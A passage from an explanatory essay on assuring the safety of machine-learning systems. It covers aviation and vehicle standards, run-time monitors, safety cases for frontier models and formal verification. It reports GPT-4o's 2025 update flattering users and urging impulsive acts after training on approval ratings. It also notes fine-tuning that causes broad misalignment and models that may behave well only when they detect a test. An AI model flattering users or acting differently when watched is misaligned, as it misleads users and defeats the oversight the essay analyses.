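OpenAI had this problem with a real product in April 2025, without any deliberately bad data. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

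The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and couldn't attribute the behaviour to a single change.

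OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the individual changes. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk and its published Model Spec explicitly discourages such behaviour. Managers released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

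The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it partly measured approval with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, the training will produce more of it and the test will count that as an improvement. Similarly, three pressure transmitters with the same calibration error will agree with one another even though all three are wrong.

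The missing evaluation is a more ordinary failure. A requirement near the top of the V model had no matching test on the other side, and a traceability review might well have found the gap. OpenAI has since added evaluations for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle, and it also concluded that no launch is small. In conventional change control, engineers sort changes by size so that they can check minor ones lightly.

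The rollback part of change control worked very well. OpenAI still had the earlier version and restored it for everyone in about a day, which a plant usually can't do after replacing its transmitters.

### Narrowing a general model

One could reply that nobody needs to assure a general-purpose model. The clinic is putting into service only an assistant that answers its own staff's questions about adult doses from a published list. That product has an intended purpose, identifiable users and a small set of hazards, which is what Khlaaf asks for. European law also gives the clinic a reason to take assurance seriously. According to Mills, a business that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider.

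How well this narrowing works depends on the method. The easiest method is to give the model standing instructions to discuss only adult doses. Instructions do affect behaviour. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic update by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions, and it reports that this removed much of the harm, but it still withdrew the model. Instructions change how likely replies are without making any reply impossible, so the range of possible behaviour stays as wide as it was.

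Fine-tuning the model on the clinic's own records doesn't limit its behaviour any more reliably. Fine-tuning makes the model better at a task without removing its other abilities, and it may change those abilities in ways that tests of dose questions would miss. If the records were carefully checked, the clinic would probably not get anything like Betley's results. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

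Ordinary software can enforce a limit on the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the clinic lets the model only choose an entry from the published list, which a separate program then displays. Whatever anyone types, the assistant can show only the right entry, the wrong entry or no entry, so it can't write a threat or invent a dose. It now has the same kind of envelope as the detector, with open inputs and a short list of outputs. The clinic can assure it in the same way, by stating an operating domain and measuring the error rate on the questions its staff actually ask.

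To achieve this, the clinic has to give up most of what the model can do. If it allows a sentence of explanation beside each dose, the sentence may be misleading even when the number is right. If it lets the assistant read patients' records, the assistant may mix up two patients. Each addition may be worth having, but it widens the range of possible behaviour and needs its own analysis. The clinic also has to keep the model's developer from replacing the version the clinic tested.

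Even a firm boundary applies only to the clinic's own product. A nurse who finds the assistant too limited can ask a general chatbot the same question on a phone.

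## What newer standards put in place of the old assumptions

Car makers already sell vehicles with learned detectors, and aircraft makers want to certify similar systems. Standards writers therefore can't wait for someone to restore the six assumptions behind the pressure trip, so they have developed substitutes. Engineers can offer evidence about training data when they have no readable design, argue explicitly for safety when a prescribed process isn't enough, and use a conventional device to monitor the network. Most of this work suits the pedestrian detector much better than the language model, and some of it sets a limit on how much harm the network's failure may cause.

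### Evidence about data and training

The second assumption behind the trip was that behaviour traces to parts. The joint AI committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, explains in its slides on a draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that this assumption fails for a learned model because the machine produces the detailed design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

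Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, calls its substitute *learning assurance*. The usual requirements still apply to the system as a whole. Below that level, engineers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements, works on new data and tolerates disturbances.

EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a W, a V model with a second V inside it. In the first V, engineers start from requirements as before. They then collect and label data to match those requirements, choose the architecture and the measures of success, train the network, and evaluate it on a separate test set. In the second V, they convert the network to run on the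 aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as it did on the development computers. Finally, they independently check that the data met the requirements and that the developers used it correctly throughout.

Requirements for data are quite different from those for a valve. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) has engineers consider whether data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For an object detector, relevance might mean that every image comes from a camera mounted about where the car's will be. Completeness might mean including images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on country roads and under street lamps. Accuracy includes rules for labelling, such as recording each pedestrian's position as the point of the body nearest the road.

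An assessor can check all of this without understanding the model's weights, and such checks catch real defects. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. In another case, developers cut an eye-disease model's errors by 30 percent without changing the model. They had used the majority vote of three specialists as the correct answer, and replaced it with a verdict the specialists reached together.

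But good data is weaker evidence than a good drawing. A dataset can easily cover each of four lighting conditions, while covering every combination of ten scene features with four values each would take about a million cases. One of those cases is a woman in a dark coat at dusk on an unlit road. McCoy's 100 networks also all learned from the same examples, so they would all meet the same data requirements, and engineers still need to test the network they will install.

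EASA's latest draft apparently acknowledges that neural networks lack traceability. According to a blog post about the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA calls the operating domain a "proxy" for it. Engineers who can't show which rule produced an output show instead that the network produced it within the declared conditions. After a failure, an investigator can use this evidence to determine whether the network should have handled the situation, but not why it failed.

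### The limit on consequences

Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level from A to E, according to what its failure could do. Levels A and B are for failures that could destroy the aircraft or seriously injure people. EASA's 2024 guidance initially accepts networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or lower, because engineers don't yet have ways to meet some of the harder objectives. It accepts networks that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. The joint committee's draft also allows nothing above level C for airborne systems, and it covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and whose weights stay fixed in service.

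Under this standard, a detector whose errors could kill someone would probably be out of scope. The ceiling reflects that evidence about data and training doesn't yet fully replace code-level design. It also limits what an assessor stands to lose if the new methods prove weaker than expected.

EASA also doesn't let designers lower the assurance level of items inside the learned component. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, however, its 2026 draft would allow a one-level reduction if the developer shows that the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good case for this, since people also die when a system that would have prevented accidents is rejected. But evidence of a net benefit is an average, so it has the same weakness as Waymo's pooled mileage.

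The committee also states in its slides that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but that safety in machine learning is also a matter of performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means "meets the threshold", so that a network can be correct and still make mistakes at the permitted rate. Engineers would not use "correct" in that sense for a pressure trip's software.

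ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers hardware faults and systematic errors, as ISO 26262 does, and also insufficient outputs, which are closer to the subject of ISO 21448. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements, set standards for the quality and completeness of data, and assemble evidence for an argument that the risk is reasonable. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) is a worked example that applies these steps to an object detector. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general but not the details of deep neural networks, so a manufacturer has to decide for itself which tests of a network are convincing.

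### An argument in place of compliance

It made sense for older standards to rely on a prescribed process when long experience linked that process to good products. Nobody has that experience with neural networks, so newer guidance puts more weight on the safety case.

AMLAS is a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces a piece of the argument in a standard pattern. The argument's top claim is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements the system's engineers gave it.

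*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the method and explains why the claim covers more than the network's overall performance. A detector could have excellent accuracy because it finds parked cars perfectly. Picardi and colleagues also have a separate team prepare the final test data, look for rare and difficult cases, and keep the data from the developers until the model is finished. This restores some of the independence that training lacks. They also want a log of every change to the training, so that there is a recorded reason for choosing the network even if there is none for its weights.

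### From a crossing to a number

Hawkins and colleagues use a pedestrian detector as one of their examples. The following steps lead from hazard to test, with a few illustrative figures added for the car and its camera.

1. **The hazard.** The car hits someone at a crossing.

2. **The distance.** The car must be able to stop before the crossing. If it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at rate *a*, its stopping distance is *d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 80 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 46 metres.

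3. **The detector's share.** When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct position.

4. **The position in the image.** Each box may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian, and the position must be right to within 5 pixels. If one pixel covers 5 centimetres at that distance, 5 pixels are 25 centimetres.

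5. **The detection rate.** The detector must identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

An engineer can derive the distance from mechanics and check the position with geometry. The fifth step relies on judgement, because nothing in the first four leads to 0.93 rather than 0.9 or 0.999.

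The engineers of the pressure trip could calculate such a number from the accident frequency they were willing to tolerate. A car maker can likewise start by deciding that the detector may miss one person in 10,000 encounters. But the test measures misses per image, not per encounter. If errors were independent, a detector with a 7 percent chance of a miss in each image would miss a person in four consecutive images only about once in 42,000 encounters. If it missed the same people in every image, it would miss 7 people in 100. An accuracy of 0.93 is compatible with either rate and with anything in between.

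"Accuracy" can count phantom pedestrians as well as missed ones, so engineers must choose which errors to include. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single measure, and they present their figures only as examples. They call the difference between what people intend and what a requirement states a "semantic gap", and don't claim to close it. Engineers check the requirements by having experts review them or by simulating a system that only just meets them. A simulation would help here, but whoever builds it must decide how the simulated misses cluster without knowing how they cluster in practice.

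Once someone has chosen 0.93 as the required accuracy, engineers can again calculate whether test results demonstrate it. If a detector gets 940 of 1,000 independent test images right, that isn't enough to show an accuracy of 0.93 with 95 percent confidence, but 9,400 of 10,000 is.

Picardi and colleagues take the case of pedestrians pushing bicycles, whom earlier systems had failed to recognise. They require the training set to contain "sufficient samples" of such people, and the evidence is an analysis showing that the group isn't under-represented. Deciding how many samples are sufficient again takes judgement, because no formula gives the number.

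Safety engineering has always involved judgement, because somebody had to decide how many accidents were tolerable. For the trip, people make that decision at the top level, and most of the numbers below follow from it. For the detector, they have to use judgement again near the bottom, to set a figure that looks calculated. AMLAS requires engineers to justify that choice in writing, so a reviewer can challenge it.

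### Safety cases for whole vehicles and for language models

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, applies the same idea to a whole self-driving vehicle. The manufacturer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard lists at length the topics the case must cover, from sensors to maintenance, but it doesn't prescribe a design method or set a pass mark. The manufacturer must also choose indicators to track in service, so that it learns when a claim in the case is false. For Waymo, each car that entered a closed lane would have been evidence against any claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes.

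A safety case can be a structured argument and still be a bad one. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. An assessor can check the claimed failure probability of a pressure trip by recalculating it. A safety case for a network contains more claims that only expert opinion supports, so it depends more on an assessor who is willing to reject it.

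Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

- The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It is capable, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but is trustworthy enough not to.
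- Other AI systems, which have earned people's trust, judge it to be safe.

The first kind of argument is the simplest, and developers rely on it as long as they can. Its evidence is failed attempts to get the model to do something dangerous. Such failures may prove little, as GPT-4o's 800 harmless answers after training on poisoned recipes show. Korbak and colleagues' outline, which Mylius examined with STPA, is an argument of the second kind. It needs assumptions about what the model might try and how quickly people would react. An argument from trustworthiness has to rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only when it detects a test. The last kind relies on advisers, so someone must first establish that they can be trusted.

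These cases replace the missing specification with a short list of outcomes that must not happen. That is a sensible way to deal with a component with no fixed purpose, and it resembles the first step of STPA. But the listed outcomes are catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, so the clinic can't use this kind of case to show that its assistant gives the right dose.

### Classes of technology and use

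IEC 61508 covers every industry, so its users needed a way to tell which AI they could treat as ordinary software. A joint committee of ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by two criteria, the first of which is how close it comes to a safety function.

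| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can decide automatically within a safety-related system | The detector triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Works within the system but doesn't decide | A network looks for early signs of wear in the trip's valve |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the system | A language model drafts code for the logic solver |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network runs the compressors, so it changes how often the trip has to act |
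| D | Can't affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A chatbot runs on a computer with no connection to the plant |

The report also classifies technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. For Class I, they can use existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, the committee knew of no suitable set of methods when it published the report. One product can contain technology from several classes. The library that multiplies a network's weights by its inputs may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

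This classification replaces the assumption that one set of methods suits every component. An assessor must first decide whether the evidence the standard requires can exist at all. Class II seems reasonable for the ACAS Xu networks, which copy a known table. The detector might also qualify, in a limited domain and with enough additional testing. A general-purpose language model that makes safety decisions looks like Class III, since nobody can say what properties it needs for uses nobody has chosen.

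The last row may be the most useful. At level D, engineers can apply the ordinary concepts of risk reduction with any class of AI, even one that keeps learning in service. They have to show that the chatbot can't affect the trip, but they don't need to understand the chatbot to do so, because the question is a conventional one about cables, permissions and shared computers.

But the scheme doesn't settle hard cases, because a component's class depends on whether engineers can satisfy "the identified set of properties", which they select case by case. Two assessors could put the same detector in Class II and Class III, and each could defend the choice. Classifications will also shift as methods improve. A network that took days to verify in 2017 now takes minutes, so some components may move from Class III to Class II without changing.

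A technical report only provides information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to have three parts. Part 1 is subtitled "Requirements", Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The coming edition of IEC 61508 refers its users elsewhere on most AI matters, so TS 22440 is an obvious candidate to fill the gap.

### A monitor that engineers can specify

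Engineers can also assure a simple, conventionally designed monitor instead of the network. The network runs the system as long as the monitor finds nothing wrong. When the monitor detects trouble, it hands control to a fallback, which may be a basic controller or may just stop the system. Computer scientists call this the Simplex architecture, and aviation engineers call it run-time assurance. TR 5469 includes this kind of switching, as well as a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits. EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to fully open the "AI black box" and wants them to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

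The approach restores nearly all six assumptions, but only for the monitor. The pressure trip is already such a monitor. If a compression plant let a neural network run its compressors, the trip would still close the valve at the same pressure, and Easton's calculation would still apply as long as the network didn't cause many more demands than a human operator does. The trip works without information about the network because a gauge measures the hazard directly, closing the valve is nearly always safe, and there is enough time to close it.

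For a car, each of those conditions is harder to meet. A radar can measure the distance to a solid object ahead, and a few lines of code can compare it with the stopping distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the same braking as before, the monitor must act while the object is still about 21 metres away. The monitor doesn't have to identify the object as a person, so it could have stopped the car for the woman at dusk if the radar had picked her up in time, whatever probability the detector gave her.

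The monitor couldn't have protected someone who was still on the pavement and about to step out. Unless it can recognise pedestrians, it can't tell that person from a lamppost, and a car that braked for every lamppost would be useless. Recognising pedestrians requires a learned component, so the engineers would again be relying on one for safety. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a lorry may be close behind, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

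A monitor's value depends on how many of the *network's own* errors it catches. If the network makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of cases and the monitor catches a share *c* of those errors, the share that gets through is

*p* × (1 − *c*)

If *p* is 1 in 100, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the network's misses leaves 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 100,000, it would have to catch 99.9 percent. Engineers have to measure *c* on the people the network misses, not on the ordinary pedestrians it finds by itself, and a monitor that uses the same camera may miss many of those people too.

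Another kind of monitor checks the network's input. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check during flight that images resemble those for which engineers established the network's performance, because otherwise the test results are a poor guide to how it will perform. Such a monitor must detect fog, a dirty lens or unfamiliar terrain. The difference between an image and the training data has no simple definition, so engineers usually need statistics or another network to measure it. The network can also give a wrong answer for an image that looks entirely ordinary.

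A monitor for a language model works well when the forbidden output has a simple form. The clinic's program can block any dose above a published maximum, but it can't detect a permitted dose of the wrong medicine unless it also knows what the doctor prescribed. To block misleading advice in general, a monitor would have to understand the advice, so developers use other models for that. Gorbett and colleagues found that models often share errors, so a monitoring model may make the same errors as the model it checks.

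### Proof for powerful AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose bringing back specification and proof for the most powerful systems. They argue that testing will not be enough for AI that could do great harm, and that developers should produce a quantitative guarantee from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a bound on how likely the system is to cause a certain harm.

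The proofs for ACAS Xu covered only the networks' advice. To prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other, Katz and colleagues would also have needed a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. Dalrymple and colleagues make such a model central to their approach, and they describe a range of options for each component, from weak ones available now to strong ones that are far off. Developers can also require a proof for each action the AI proposes, with a fallback when the proof fails, instead of proving something about the whole AI.

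Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. A proof is only as good as the world model it relies on, and nobody has an adequate model for many of the worst dangers. To prove that a new molecule won't harm people, a developer would need a model of the human body far beyond anything in biology, and data about those people's bodies. Dickson also doubted that AI would soon help enough to overcome these limits.

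Judging by verifier speed alone, that last doubt has held up less well than the others. But faster proof mostly helps with the third component, and the first two still have the problems that have come up with every method so far. The specification must define what counts as harm, and doing that for a capable agent is as hard as listing its dangerous commands in STPA. The world model has to include everything that matters, and at Moerdijk everyone's model of the catalyst was out of date.

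Supporters can answer that the model needn't be exact. It can include every outcome that scientists consider possible, so that a proof holds whichever one occurs. This works well where engineers already have good models, such as for electricity networks or the compression plant. Where knowledge is poor, the model has to include nearly every outcome, and the verifier then rejects nearly every useful action. The clinic's assistant would face this problem, because someone would have to model how a nurse reads a sentence.

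The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues still has an advantage, because it would make developers publish the world model and the specification as separate, readable objects. Critics could then point to what is missing from either one, which they can't do with assumptions a network has absorbed from its data.

### Which documents apply to language models

Several of these documents are drafts or proposals, and few of their writers had language models in view.

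| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage of language models |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance | Left to later issues |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026, comments closed in August | Included, under strict limits |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, publication due by 31 December 2026 | Excluded, since it covers only supervised learning |
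| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | None specific, written for machine learning in road vehicles |
| AMLAS | Version 1 published in February 2021 as guidance | None specific, written mainly for supervised learning |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | None specific, written for autonomous products |
| TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 as an informative report | None specific, written for AI in general |
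| TS 22440 | In development | None specific, written for AI in general |
| Frontier safety cases | Research proposals | Written for them |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Research proposal | Written for powerful AI of any kind |

Publication dates for the drafts tend to slip. In August 2025 the joint committee was still working through about 1,800 comments on ARP6983 / ED-324 and hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the end of December for that document and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning. Comments on the committee draft of the third part of TS 22440 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

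EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The draft aviation standard excludes language models partly because of how developers train them, since a chat assistant also learns from unlabelled text and from rewards. EASA (2026) has added reinforcement learning to its own latest draft, along with systems that operate without a person present. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft also allows ready-made language models if their failure can't do much harm and developers evaluate their performance carefully. The draft still excludes artificial general intelligence,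 which EASA considers impossible to certify at present. The systems EASA would certify have specific jobs in defined contexts, so a developer who wanted to put a language model in a cockpit would first have to give it a specific job there.
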